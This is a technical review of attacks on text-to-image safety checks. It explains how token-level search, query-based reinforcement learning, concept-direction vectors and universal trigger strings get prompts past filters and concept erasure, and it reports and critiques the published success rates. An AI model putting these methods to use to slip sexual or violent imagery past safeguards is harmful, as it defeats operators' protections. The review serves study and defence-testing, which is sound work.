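# Semantic and universal attacks on text-to-image safety: how they work, what access they need and how to test for them

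## How a text-to-image service checks for unsafe content

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Companies offer these models through websites, chat assistants and programming interfaces. The models can produce sexual, violent or hateful pictures, so companies put checks on the prompt, inside the model and on the finished picture.

Researchers test the checks by attacking them. In a token-level attack, a program searches over words or word fragments for a string that meets a numerical objective, and the result is often gibberish. In a semantic attack, the attacker describes the scene in natural language that seems harmless but produces an unsafe image. A universal (input-agnostic) attack has a component that the attacker makes once and reuses on many prompts or images. The success of each attack depends on which checks the service uses.

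### From prompt to picture

The prompt "an oil painting of a wounded soldier on a battlefield" is mildly borderline. The policies in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety document for an image generator inside ChatGPT, generally permit violence in artistic or fictional settings but not photorealistic gore in certain contexts.

A prompt filter first accepts or refuses the prompt, before any image is generated. In some systems, a language model then rewrites it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) lists one such method, ORES, which uses a large language model both to filter prompts and to rewrite them into safer ones. The rewritten text that reaches the image model differs from what the user typed, which matters for any attack that relies on an exact string.

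The text encoder then turns the prompt into vectors that guide the picture. Stable Diffusion, the open-source model that most papers test, uses the text encoder of CLIP, a system with one encoder for text and another for images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the picture is then generated. The process starts from random noise in a compressed version of the image. At each step, a denoising network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt's vectors and once without. The system exaggerates the difference between the two estimates to make the picture match the prompt more closely, then removes some of the noise. After the last step, a decoder expands the result into pixels.

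An image checker then accepts or withholds the picture, and the user sees either the soldier or a refusal.

### Embeddings and image checkers

Several of these checks compare embeddings. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a text or an image. Embeddings with similar meanings lie close together, and in practice each has hundreds of entries. Two embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' magnitudes.

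cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It depends only on the vectors' directions, so doubling every number in a vector doesn't change it. CLIP places texts and images in a shared space, so the same formula can compare an image with a sentence.

Suppose an image checker stores the vector (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, for the concept "graphic injury". It withholds any picture that scores above 0.80. The numbers here are invented.

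| Picture | Vector | Product with (2, 1, 2) | Lengths multiplied | Similarity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of an open wound | (2, 2, 1) | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.89 | Withheld |
| Painting of the soldier | (−1, 2, 2) | −2 + 2 + 4 = 4 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.44 | Shown |
| Gory scene in an unusual style | (0, 3, 4) | 0 + 3 + 8 = 11 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 0.73 | Shown |
| Pasta in tomato sauce | (4, 3, 0) | 8 + 3 + 0 = 11 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 0.73 | Shown |

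The checker classifies the top two rows correctly but misses the gory scene. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would catch it but would also block the pasta picture, because the two have the same score. To tell them apart, the developer would need a better embedding, more stored concepts or a different kind of checker.

Many image checkers use a classifier, a model trained to sort pictures into safe and unsafe, instead of a stored concept. The classifier usually also produces a score, so someone still has to choose a cut-off, with the same trade-off between missing gore and withholding harmless pictures of pasta.

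### Prompt filters that match words, and filters that judge meaning

The simplest prompt filter is a blocklist, which compares the words of the prompt with a dictionary of banned terms. If the dictionary contains "wounded", the filter blocks the prompt for the soldier painting and any prompt for a first-aid poster that uses the word. It also lets through harmful prompts that contain no listed term.

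A meaning-based filter either classifies a prompt by where its embedding lies or gives the whole prompt to a language model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models*, describe the embedding version as a classifier that identifies sensitive prompts "within the feature space". GuardT2I, included in Kim and Qi's survey, is an example of the language-model version. Such a filter can let the soldier through and still refuse a gory scene that contains no banned word, at least if its training covered something similar. However, Zhang and colleagues, in their 2024 survey, judged the defences of the time less successful against prompts that leave out the explicit words.

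### Concept erasure

Unlike filtering, concept erasure changes a model's weights or its generation process so that the model no longer depicts a chosen concept. It can target an artist's style as well as nudity, and Kim and Qi use Van Gogh as their running example.

One way to erase Van Gogh is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. The engineers pick a harmless stand-in, here "artist", and train the denoising network until its noise estimate for "Van Gogh" agrees with the estimate that the original network would have made for "artist". In symbols, with z for the noisy picture at a given step, the training minimises

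‖ new(z, "Van Gogh") − original(z, "artist") ‖²

A request for a Van Gogh then yields a generic painting. Engineers can apply the same idea to the CLIP text encoder, so that the two phrases receive nearly the same vector. They can then move the altered encoder to any other image model that uses CLIP. This requires a large and carefully built dataset. To build one such dataset, CoPro, researchers had a language model write unsafe prompts, and made safe counterparts that kept the context but dropped the harmful concept.

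Fine-tuning is slow and can damage the model's other abilities. Closed-form editing avoids the training loop by solving a least-squares problem to directly compute new versions of the matrices that carry text information into the image.

Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged and intervene during image generation. In SLD, the developer lists unwanted concepts in advance, such as nudity and blood, and the system steers the denoising away from them.

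The training formula above defines the erasure by one text vector, that of the concept's usual name. Testing is needed to find out whether a different description can still lead the model to the same picture.

### What the user gets back

In the metaphor paper, Zhang and colleagues list three results that a query to a protected model can return: nothing, which the user sees as a refusal; the normal picture, M(x), where x is the prompt; or a sanitised picture, M′(x), from a model with an internal defence such as concept erasure. They use the same notation for a block by the prompt filter and a block by the image checker, so a refusal need not reveal which check caused it.

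They then merge M(x) and M′(x) into a single outcome, because the user cannot tell which one produced a returned picture. This simplification is reasonable. Someone who asks for a wounded soldier and receives a soldier with no visible wound has no output from an unprotected model to compare it with. Generation starts from random noise, so the same prompt can give a different picture each time, and the model may just have followed the prompt badly. The intervention is sometimes obvious. For example, one erasure method in Kim and Qi's survey makes the model return structurally degraded pictures for the erased concept. But a developer who wants a pleasant product will prefer a sanitised picture that looks normal.

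Commercial services do sometimes answer an unsafe request with a safe picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a "thinking" mode that reasons and uses tools before it draws, and reports that the company trained this mode to turn unsafe requests into safe ones. On prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke violations, the standard mode produced a violating picture 22.0% of the time before any blocking, compared with 6.7% for thinking mode. A tester who counted every returned picture as a breach would badly overstate how often thinking mode produces violating pictures.

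### What an attack has to achieve

An attack succeeds only if the request passes the checks, the picture matches what the attacker asked for, and the picture is harmful.

In the formal statement by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker starts with a sensitive prompt that the defences stop from producing its picture, and looks for a substitute prompt that meets two conditions. The service must return a picture, and the cosine similarity between that picture and the *original* sensitive prompt, as scored by an image-text matching model, must exceed a threshold. The comparison has to use the original prompt because a picture can match the substitute perfectly while showing nothing objectionable.

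Even when the original prompt is harmful, a picture that meets the similarity threshold may not be. One similarity score covers the whole scene, so a battlefield with the right smoke, uniform and posture could meet the threshold with the wound missing. The survey by Zhang and colleagues instead defines this kind of attack by its result, which is that the adversarial prompt gets past the safeguards and the picture contains the malicious concept. A person or a classifier has to judge the picture separately to check for that concept.

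The definition must also keep the requirement that the image match the request. If a service returns an unrelated obscene picture when asked for the soldier, its safety has failed, but the attacker has shown no control over the output.

### What current services run

The research literature developed around Stable Diffusion. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's wide use, citing a count of more than 12 billion images, or 80% of the AI images on the internet. That share has probably fallen since that 2024 survey. Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim of more than four billion images a week across its services, which comes to 12 billion in three weeks. Research has partly expanded to other models. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion, the FLUX model and one commercial system, OpenAI's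 DALL·E 3, against eight external and six internal defences.

OpenAI's current set-up differs from the Stable Diffusion one at nearly every stage. DALL·E was a diffusion model, but the GPT-4o image generator, released in March 2025, is autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture in sequence, with each part depending on the parts before it. OpenAI describes this generator as natively embedded within ChatGPT. It has no obvious counterpart to the CLIP text encoder for an attack to target. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0 does not describe that model's architecture.

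The prompt check has changed more than the image model. With GPT-4o, the chat model can decline to start the image tool, and if it starts the tool, text and image classifiers can still block the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes checks by a large language model that evaluate the request before it reaches the image system. Within the image system, a "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to reason about prompt intent and content policy, examines every text and image input, and then the finished image before the user sees it. Blocklists and fixed similarity thresholds are much cruder, and a paper whose attack defeats them has not shown that the attack would also defeat these newer checks.

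These services also accept uploaded images, so a user can split an unsafe request between a harmless sentence and an image. OpenAI analyses the text and image together to catch malicious edits. Text-only tests do not cover this check.

OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't mention concept erasure. The company filters its training data and uses rules to block some content that a researcher might remove by editing the model's weights. For example, GPT-4o could produce pictures in the style of a living artist, but OpenAI added a refusal for such requests. OpenAI also reviews conversations afterward for signs of biological misuse and suspends some accounts where it finds a pattern. Suspension doesn't stop an attacker who runs Stable Diffusion on a private machine, because that doesn't require an account.

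For Images 2.0, OpenAI measured what each layer would have caught alone. An automated grader first labelled the pictures that violated policy, based on a consensus of ten judgements.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violated policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
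| Of these, caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

The checks missed violations in almost the same share of all pictures, 0.9% and 0.8%. They caught a smaller share of thinking mode's violations, perhaps because the training had already removed the easy cases. In both modes the image check caught more than the prompt check, and in standard mode the prompt check caught only 60 violations that the image check missed. This matters particularly for semantic attacks, because their harmless wording is meant to get past the prompt check and doesn't hide what is in the picture.

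Outcomes also vary widely by subject. On the Images 2.5 test prompts for sexual content, the more capable of OpenAI's two models, Sunburst, returned a safe picture for 10.4% and the system blocked 89.1%. For hate, 87.7% produced a safe picture and 11.9% were blocked. The difficulty of telling a sanitised picture from a normal one therefore arises much more with some subjects than with others. Across all subjects, 1.09% of Sunburst's test prompts would have led to the user seeing an unsafe picture, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. The difference was not statistically significant.

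Stricter checking can also block more permissible requests, an effect OpenAI measured for GPT-4o. On prompts from outside testers, adding the chat model's refusals to the other checks raised the share of safe outcomes from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of permissible requests that were allowed from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts that reflected ordinary use, both figures changed by 0.3 percentage points.

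OpenAI made all of these measurements itself. It says its findings for Images 2.5 apply only to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and the configurations it tested, and warns that the automated labels may contain errors. Testing with a fixed set of prompts cannot show what happens when an attacker tries something else after a refusal.

OpenAI announced the newest version, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026). It can make short animations, and Arab 48 reports from its system card that a violation can now lie in the movement or the order of the frames even when every frame is acceptable. OpenAI added controls for this, some stricter than those for still pictures, but conceded that such violations remain hard to detect. On 3,077 difficult image prompts, unsafe output got past the checks in 1.72% of cases for Sunburst and 2.14% for the faster model, Flare.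 Those figures are higher than the ones published for version 2.5, but OpenAI found no statistically significant overall difference between the two versions.

Other developers may check for unsafe content differently, and Google publishes less about its checks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) lists dataset filtering, several kinds of safety training and "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". It does not specify whether the safety filtering applies to the prompt, the picture or both, or report how often unsafe pictures get through.

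## How token-level attacks work, and how semantic and universal attacks differ

A blocklist compares letters, but the image model works from the vectors that the text encoder produces. Token-level attacks exploit that difference by using a string that isn't on the blocklist but has nearly the same vector as a banned word. The filter lets the string through, and the model generates the banned content.

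### The token-level objective

The text encoder first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. CLIP's vocabulary holds nearly 50,000 of them. A user can type them in any order, including orders that spell no word in any language, and the encoder will still return a vector. The attacker looks for the sequence s that does best on this objective:

maximise cos(E(s), E(r)), where s contains no blocked word

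Here E is the text encoder and r is the request that the service refused. Some attacks rebuild the whole prompt this way, while others replace only the word that caused the refusal.

Token-level attacks tend to produce gibberish because it is harder to block than real words. If a filter bans "dog", "poodle" may get through, but whoever maintains the list can add breeds. They can't add every meaningless sequence, because three tokens from a vocabulary of 48,000 can form about 110 trillion sequences. Attackers can't try them all either, so the methods differ mainly in how they narrow the search.

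### Gradient search

An attacker who has the encoder's weights can calculate a gradient, which shows how the mismatch between the two embeddings, L = 1 − cos(E(s), E(r)), would change if a token's vector moved slightly. Write g for the gradient at one position in the string, e for the vector of the token now there, and e′ for the vector of a possible replacement. The swap changes L by roughly

(e′ − e) · g

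As an invented example, let e = (1, 0) and g = (2, −1). A replacement at (0, 1) gives (−1, 1) · (2, −1) = −3, so the mismatch should fall. A replacement at (2, 1) gives (1, 1) · (2, −1) = 1, so the mismatch should rise. The same g applies to every candidate, so a single gradient calculation ranks the whole vocabulary for that position. The estimate is reliable only for small moves, and swapping tokens can be a large move, so a program can check promising candidates with the encoder before it keeps one and repeats the process.

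Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Discovering Universal Semantic Triggers for Text-to-Image Synthesis* that most image models of the time used a publicly available text encoder, usually CLIP. An attacker could easily get the encoder's weights and have white-box access to it without knowing anything about the rest of the service. OpenAI's current generators have no obvious equivalent to this public encoder, which is one reason to treat these methods as historical.

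MMA-Diffusion (2024) is the gradient attack that later papers most often use as a baseline. It tries to reconstruct the meaning of the whole refused sentence, and it can alter an input image to get the result past the image checker. Prompting4Debugging, from about the same time, automatically searches for prompts that expose faults in a diffusion model's safeguards.

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Unfiltered and Unseen*, measured how often MMA-Diffusion's strings produce forbidden content when no filter blocks them. They generated two images per prompt and counted a success if an automatic detector flagged at least one. On an unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.5, the success rate averaged 92.4% across three detectors. It fell to 30.1% on a model fine-tuned to erase concepts (a method called ESD) and to 40.1% with the strongest setting of SLD. A close match in the text encoder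 is much less effective when the developer has changed how the rest of the model uses the vector.

### Search by queries

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who cannot see inside the service. The attacker pays for each query and gets back a picture or a refusal. The attacker also runs a text encoder on their own machine, but this encoder doesn't have to match the service's. On Stable Diffusion, the attack's success rate was 100% with either a matching or a different encoder, and the number of queries barely changed.

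The program replaces the sensitive words with sampled tokens and sends the result to the service. If the service refuses, the program tries again. If the service returns a picture, the program calculates the cosine similarity between the picture and the original refused prompt, and it stops once the score is high enough. A small neural network proposes the replacements and is trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its choices to increase a reward. The reward is the similarity score when the service returns a picture, and a penalty that grows as the search goes on when it refuses.

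Learning from the filter's answers saved many queries. Against the image checker that ships with Stable Diffusion, SneakyPrompt needed 9.5 queries per prompt on average, compared with 189 for a greedy search, which fixes one fragment at a time, and 1,094 for brute force. On OpenAI's DALL·E 2, whose filter outsiders could not inspect, its success rate was 57.15%, with about 24 queries per prompt. The paper defines success rate as successes divided by queries, which cannot be right, since a method that needs 9.5 queries per success could not reach the reported 100%. The figures make sense as the share of prompts that succeeded.

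Gradient methods don't always need white-box access. *PLA* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates a gradient by querying the service. It shifts the parameters of a prompt generator slightly in one direction and then in the opposite direction, queries the service each time, and compares the two losses to find which way to move. If both queries return a black image, the losses are the same and the comparison gives no direction. *UPAM* (Peng, Ke and Liu, 2024) handles that case by trying many variations of its generator and estimating a direction from which ones the service refused. The term "gradient-based" in a paper's title or abstract is therefore weak evidence of the access its attack requires.

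### The search starts again for every prompt

Both MMA-Diffusion and SneakyPrompt search for a string that suits one refused prompt. They start over for each new prompt, and Yan and colleagues note that they do so even when two prompts contain the same sensitive word. When the search relies on queries, repeating it costs money and creates a record of refusals, which matters if the company reviews accounts.

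Yang and colleagues tested one kind of reuse by resubmitting finished adversarial prompts. Against text filters, every prompt that had worked once worked again, because the filter receives the same text. Against Stable Diffusion's checker, which examines the picture, the rate dropped to 69.35% because each run starts from new random noise. On DALL·E 2 it was 100%. But a finished prompt only produces the same scene again, so an attacker who wants a different scene still has to search for a new prompt.

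### Nonsense is easy to notice

The strings often read as gibberish. *Mirage* (2026), a paper about attacks on image checkers, lists high perplexity as a weakness of MMA-Diffusion's text attack. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and random-looking strings score very high. A service could refuse any prompt above a set perplexity without working out what image it would produce.

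Yang and colleagues suggested an even simpler check, which rejects words not found in a dictionary. They called it naive, said that no existing filter used it, and expected later attacks to limit their search to real words. It would also reject many names, slang terms and foreign words. Still, a developer can add it with little effort, and it would stop many of the prompts printed in the 2023 paper.

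Nonsense strings also do badly against some filters that aren't designed to detect them. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, tested several attacks on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo behind a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text. The classifier let through 7.65% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts and 34% of SneakyPrompt's. It may have reacted to the words around the nonsense, so these figures don't measure how detectable the nonsense itself is, but they do show that avoiding a word list is much easier than passing a trained classifier.

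### A close embedding is not yet a successful attack

Zheng and colleagues make a more basic objection, that the token-level objective is only a proxy for what the attacker wants. The attacker wants a prompt that passes the filters and produces a harmful picture matching the refused request. Most searches of a single prompt instead maximise something easy to calculate, usually the similarity of two text embeddings, so a prompt with an excellent score can still be refused or produce a harmless picture. To optimise the real aim by gradient, the attacker would have to differentiate through the text filter, the whole image model and the image checker, which requires white-box access to all of them and an impractical amount of computation.

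The argument applies only partly to SneakyPrompt. Its default score uses the returned picture and the filter's result, and Zheng and colleagues themselves class it with the methods that learn from feedback. However, Yang and colleagues also built a version that compares only text embeddings before it sends a query, and its results support the argument. This version cut queries from 9.5 to 2.2 per prompt, and success fell only slightly, from 100% to 96.4%. But its pictures matched the original prompts less closely. Their FID, which measures distance from the pictures those prompts produce without a filter, rose from 108 to 149.

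Even SneakyPrompt's default reward contains no separate score for harm, so a picture can earn a high reward with the harmful part missing.

### JANUS: training a distribution on feedback

One response is to train a large language model by reinforcement learning to write attack prompts, using the service's real answers as the reward. Zheng and colleagues consider this effective but resource-intensive. Their method, JANUS, replaces the language model with something much smaller.

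It begins with two versions of the request, the refused prompt and a copy without the explicit words. Around each one it builds a probability distribution over token strings, so that a random draw gives a string with an embedding close to that version's. It then mixes them:

p = α × (distribution around the refused prompt) + (1 − α) × (distribution around the clean copy)

With α = 0.7, JANUS draws seven in ten prompts from the neighbourhood of the refused prompt. It sends all the drawn prompts to the service and gives no reward when the service refuses. When the service returns a picture, the reward is higher the more harmful an automatic detector rates it. An extra term in the reward encourages variety. JANUS then adjusts α to draw more often from the neighbourhood whose prompts received higher rewards.

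This explains why training α helps. Prompts near the clean copy pass the filter but produce tame pictures, while the filter catches most prompts near the refused one. In the paper's tests, no fixed value did as well as the trained one on both measures. A version with a single distribution passed the text filter slightly more often than the full method (97.00% against 94.25%) but succeeded less often overall (26.87% against 44.50%), so an evaluator who looked only at the text filter would have picked the less effective attack.

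JANUS still relies on the proxy, though. It uses embedding similarity to build both distributions, and its reward doesn't measure whether the picture matches the request. JANUS argues that the construction already takes care of this, and proves that the average similarity of a draw cannot fall below the lower of the two distributions' averages, but this is true of any weighted average. If draws near the refused prompt had an average similarity of 0.9 and draws near the clean copy averaged 0.5, the proof would guarantee an average of only 0.5.

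On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, the attack raised the main success measure, ASR-8, to 43.15%, from 25.30% for the best earlier method. A prompt counts as successful if it passes the text filter and at least one of eight pictures both passes the image filter and is judged unsafe by a separate detector. The test used ten adversarial variants of each of 200 requests, so 43.15% is a share of the 2,000 variants (863 succeeded), not of the requests. ASR-8 does not measure whether the pictures match the request, which the paper reports separately.

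The best earlier method, QFA (query-free attack), was designed to disrupt pictures, not to produce forbidden ones. In the table, PGJ is a perception-guided attack that uses a language model to reword the request. The last column multiplies the share of prompts that passed the text filter by the share of those that then succeeded with eight pictures, which is the paper's stated method for calculating the overall rate.

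| Method | Passed text filter | Success, one picture | Success, eight pictures | Product, eight pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JANUS | 94.25% | 12.40% | 43.15% | 43.97% |
| QFA | 37.00% | 9.85% | 25.30% | 10.60% |
| PGJ | 32.75% | 5.40% | 17.15% | 13.50% |
| SneakyPrompt | 34.00% | 5.36% | 11.24% | 10.54% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 7.65% | 1.30% | 4.00% | 1.16% |

QFA's reported figure of 25.30% doesn't match the paper's own formula, which gives 10.60%, so either the overall figure or one of its two components is wrong. JANUS ranks first either way, but the size of its lead is uncertain and would be larger if 10.60% is correct. The lead also depends heavily on the number of attempts. JANUS's reported lead over QFA is almost 18 percentage points with eight pictures and 2.55 with one.

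On DALL·E 3, the method's success rate was 3.39% with eight pictures and zero with one. A second table in the same paper lists 1.39% for the full method with eight pictures. Optimising the real aim better helped a lot against an open model with published filters but very little against a commercial service, even one that OpenAI has since replaced.

### What an attack changes, and what it reuses

"Semantic" and "universal" describe separate properties of an attack, though papers often use them as if they were rival types. "Semantic" concerns whether the attacker changes the tokens or the meaning of the description. "Universal" concerns whether the attacker makes a component once and reuses it across requests. These properties can be combined in four ways.

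| | Made afresh for each request | One component reused across requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Tokens changed** | MMA-Diffusion (text part), Prompting4Debugging, SneakyPrompt, JANUS | Universal Semantic Triggers, U3-Attack (text part), Ring-A-Bell in part |
| **Meaning changed** | Perception-guided and metaphor-based attacks | UPAM |

JANUS belongs at the top left because it builds its distributions around one request. They can yield many prompts for that request, but a different request needs new distributions.

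Token search can produce a universal component. Zhai and colleagues searched for a short, meaningless string that would push *any* prompt towards a chosen subject. Their program used a gradient ranking like the one above, but instead of matching one refused prompt, it added up the mismatch over many ordinary captions. For each caption, it compared the caption plus the string with a version that named the subject openly. A string that lowers the total works on average across the captions, and they tested it on captions from a different collection.

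They called the result a Universal Semantic Trigger. The name fits the grid awkwardly because "semantic" refers to the subject that appears in the picture. The attacker changes only tokens, and the string means nothing to a reader.

They scored each trigger by how far it moved the picture towards the target subject, on a scale where 0 is no movement and 1 is the movement an explicit request would cause. Their four-token triggers scored 0.73 for nudity, 0.67 for blood and violence, and 1.02 for the look of an oil painting. Random strings never exceeded 0.09. A high score shows that a trigger influences the picture, but not that the prompt would pass a filter, which a complete attack also requires.

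U3-Attack, by Yan and colleagues, uses token search to prepare a set of substitutes for each sensitive word, then reuses that set for any prompt containing the word. The attack also includes a reusable image patch, but the grid covers only text. Ring-A-Bell reuses a general representation of an unsafe concept, but Yan and colleagues count it among the methods that optimise each prompt separately, so it only partly fits the top-right cell.

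In the bottom-left cell, the perception-guided attack has a language model reword each request separately, and the metaphor-based attack of Zhang and colleagues also produces new wording for each one. Using the same general-purpose language model every time doesn't make an attack universal, because the attacker didn't make the model for the attack. If such a model counted as a reused component, nearly every attack would be universal.

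UPAM is the best candidate for the last cell. Peng and colleagues keep a language model's weights fixed so that it continues to write normal sentences, and train a small add-on using the service's responses. The model and add-on together form a rewriter that turns new requests into natural-sounding prompts without a new search. The attacker reuses the rewriter, but the text sent to the service differs each time. Blocking one prompt therefore would not block the attack, whereas a fixed trigger string can be added to a blocklist once it is known.

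### Where reusable attacks came from

Reusable attacks on text-to-image models grew out of older research on image recognition and language models. In 2017 Brown and colleagues described the adversarial patch, a small printed pattern that can be placed in many different scenes to mislead an image classifier. Later researchers used patches against person detectors, thermal cameras and captioning systems. Yan and colleagues cite this work as the model for their image patch.

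Zhai and colleagues trace their text triggers to a "hidden vocabulary" that researchers had noticed in image models. As Peng and colleagues recount, Daras and Dimakis reported in 2022 that nonsense text could get past DALL·E 2's text filter, and Millière made further strings by joining word fragments from several languages. Those strings kept their effect in different prompts and positions, but people had found them largely by hand. Gradient search over tokens, which others had already developed for language models, automated the discovery. U3-Attack's text search also uses a method from language models, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for universal attacks on chat models.

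### What reuse saves

Yan and colleagues report that U3-Attack takes 2.74 minutes to produce one adversarial prompt and MMA-Diffusion takes 30.64 minutes. At those rates, 100 prompts would take about 4.6 hours with U3-Attack and 51 hours with MMA-Diffusion.

The comparison is fair only if it includes the time spent on the reusable part. If preparation takes B minutes and each prompt then takes c minutes, n prompts take

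B + n × c

The paper doesn't say whether the 2.74 minutes includes a share of B. It credits the speed to choosing from a "predefined paraphrase set", which suggests that the set existed before timing began. But choosing requires only a few quick similarity calculations, and 2.74 minutes is a surprisingly long time for that, so the figure may include some of the preparation.

If the 2.74 minutes exclude preparation entirely, U3-Attack is still faster than MMA-Diffusion over 100 prompts as long as the unreported preparation time is under 46.5 hours. Each set works for only one sensitive word, though, so if the 100 prompts contain 20 different sensitive words, the attacker needs 20 sets and has about 2.3 hours on average to prepare each one. The paper does report a preparation time for the image patch, 13.7 hours, which is 8.2 minutes per image over 100 images.

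Choosing MMA-Diffusion as the comparison matters more than any of this. Zheng and colleagues timed some of the same methods on the same type of graphics card and got very different results for two of them.

| Method | Minutes per prompt (Yan and colleagues) | Hours for 100 | Minutes per success (Zheng and colleagues) | Hours for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 30.64 | 51.1 | 25.85 | 43.1 |
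| QFA | 28.68 | 47.8 | 1.37 | 2.3 |
| SneakyPrompt | 13.26 | 22.1 | 1.37 | 2.3 |
| U3-Attack (text part) | 2.74 | 4.6 | – | – |
| JANUS | – | – | 1.46 | 2.4 |
| PGJ | – | – | 0.91 | 1.5 |

The columns measure slightly different things, and the target models differ. Yan and colleagues also rewrote QFA for their tests, which may explain some of its gap. Neither paper explains the tenfold difference in SneakyPrompt's time. On the faster timings, three methods that run a new search for every request would finish 100 prompts sooner than U3-Attack does with its prepared sets, and so would PGJ, which runs no token search. Reuse clearly saves time compared with MMA-Diffusion, but the published timings don't show whether it saves any compared with the faster methods.

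## Universal attacks: one component reused across many inputs

Researchers have built universal attacks that reuse a direction in the embedding space, a short token string, a learned vector, a small change to the model's weights, an image patch or a set of substitute strings. These components differ in how much work they leave for each new prompt or picture, and in how well they work on a model or checker other than the one the attacker used to make them.

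### Ring-A-Bell: a reusable direction and a new prompt each time

Because a text encoder places similar meanings close together, the step from a peaceful scene to a violent version of the same scene should point in roughly the same direction, whatever else the scene contains. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, estimated that direction from pairs of texts that differed only in one concept. They subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair and averaged the differences:

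c = average of [E(text with the concept) − E(text without it)]

Suppose, for example, that the texts about a wounded and an unhurt soldier differ by (2, 0, 1), and the texts about a street during and before a riot differ by (2, 2, 1). The average is (2, 1, 1). Subtraction removes what the two texts in each pair share, such as the soldier or the street, and averaging reduces whatever is specific to one pair.

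The attacker can add this vector to the embedding of any prompt. If a prompt has the embedding (1, 4, 2), the sum is (3, 5, 3), which represents the same scene with violence in it. But a service accepts only text, so a program must search for tokens whose embedding is close to (3, 5, 3). The program must repeat this search for every prompt, so the attacker can reuse the concept vector but not the finished prompt.

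Hsu and colleagues ran 95 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts from I2P, an established set of problematic prompts, on Stable Diffusion and on seven versions of it with some form of concept removal. They generated one image per prompt and used an automatic detector to judge it. The table gives the share of prompts that produced nudity or violent content, with no image checker in place.

| Model | Nudity, original prompts | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Violence, original prompts | Violence, Ring-A-Bell |
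|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, unaltered | 52.6% | 93.7% | 60.4% | 96.4% |
| ESD | 12.6% | 35.8% | 42.4% | 54.0% |
| SLD, maximum | 2.1% | 42.1% | 16.0% | 19.2% |
| SLD, strong | 12.6% | 61.1% | 20.8% | 50.0% |
| SLD, medium | 30.5% | 91.6% | 34.0% | 76.4% |
| Negative prompts | 4.2% | 34.7% | 28.0% | 80.0% |
| Concept Ablation | 58.9% | 89.5% | 62.0% | 97.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 37.9% | 68.4% | 50.4% | 79.6% |

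Negative prompting gives the model terms to avoid. Concept Ablation trains the model to treat a concept as a broader one, and Forget-Me-Not weakens the link between a concept's words and the picture.

The attack's success rates need to be compared with those for the original prompts. The original nudity prompts succeeded slightly more often with Concept Ablation than on the unaltered model, so the 89.5% success rate is no evidence that the attack restored anything. Against ESD, the attack had a real effect on nudity, raising the number of successful prompts from 12 to 34 out of 95. For violence, it added less than 12 percentage points to ESD's failure rate, which was already two in five without any attack. Against SLD's maximum setting, the attack worked for nudity but made little difference for violence.

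The paper also reports higher success rates for Ring-A-Bell-Union, which counts a prompt as successful if any of three configurations works. On ESD, the rates are 55.8% for nudity and 86.0% for violence. The original prompts had only one try each, so the single-configuration rates are the fairer comparison.

Adding Stable Diffusion's image checker reduced the attack's success on ESD from 35.8% to 9.5% for nudity, but only from 54.0% to 49.2% for violence. The checker recognised nudity much better than blood or weapons.

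A concept vector also depends on the pairs used to build it. Hsu and colleagues built one violence vector from texts about blood and another from a larger set that added firearms and robbery. The second vector did worse on seven of the eight models, falling from 66.0% to 54.0% on ESD. They suggest that the detector recognises blood more readily than other violence. If so, part of the blood-only vector's advantage comes from the detector, and a "violence" score partly measures how much blood the pictures contain.

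Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and Runway's Gen-2 blocked nearly all of Ring-A-Bell's unedited nudity prompts. The researchers had to edit an average of 44.5 tokens per nudity prompt by hand on DALL·E 2 and 36.75 on Midjourney, but only 1.33 on Stable Diffusion XL. These figures are from September 2023, and all four services have since changed.

### Trigger strings

An attacker using a universal semantic trigger only has to add the finished string to each prompt. Zhai and colleagues found that a trigger prepared for one position in a caption still worked in others, so a filter could not catch it by checking only one position.

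The 1,000 captions used to find the triggers and another 1,000 used to test them were all about people. The results show that a trigger works across many descriptions of people, but not that it would add the same subject to a landscape or a product photograph.

Their main score is also weak because it uses CLIP to measure how far a picture has moved towards the target subject, and they also used CLIP's text encoder to find the triggers. A trigger could in principle score well because of a quirk in CLIP that no human viewer would notice.

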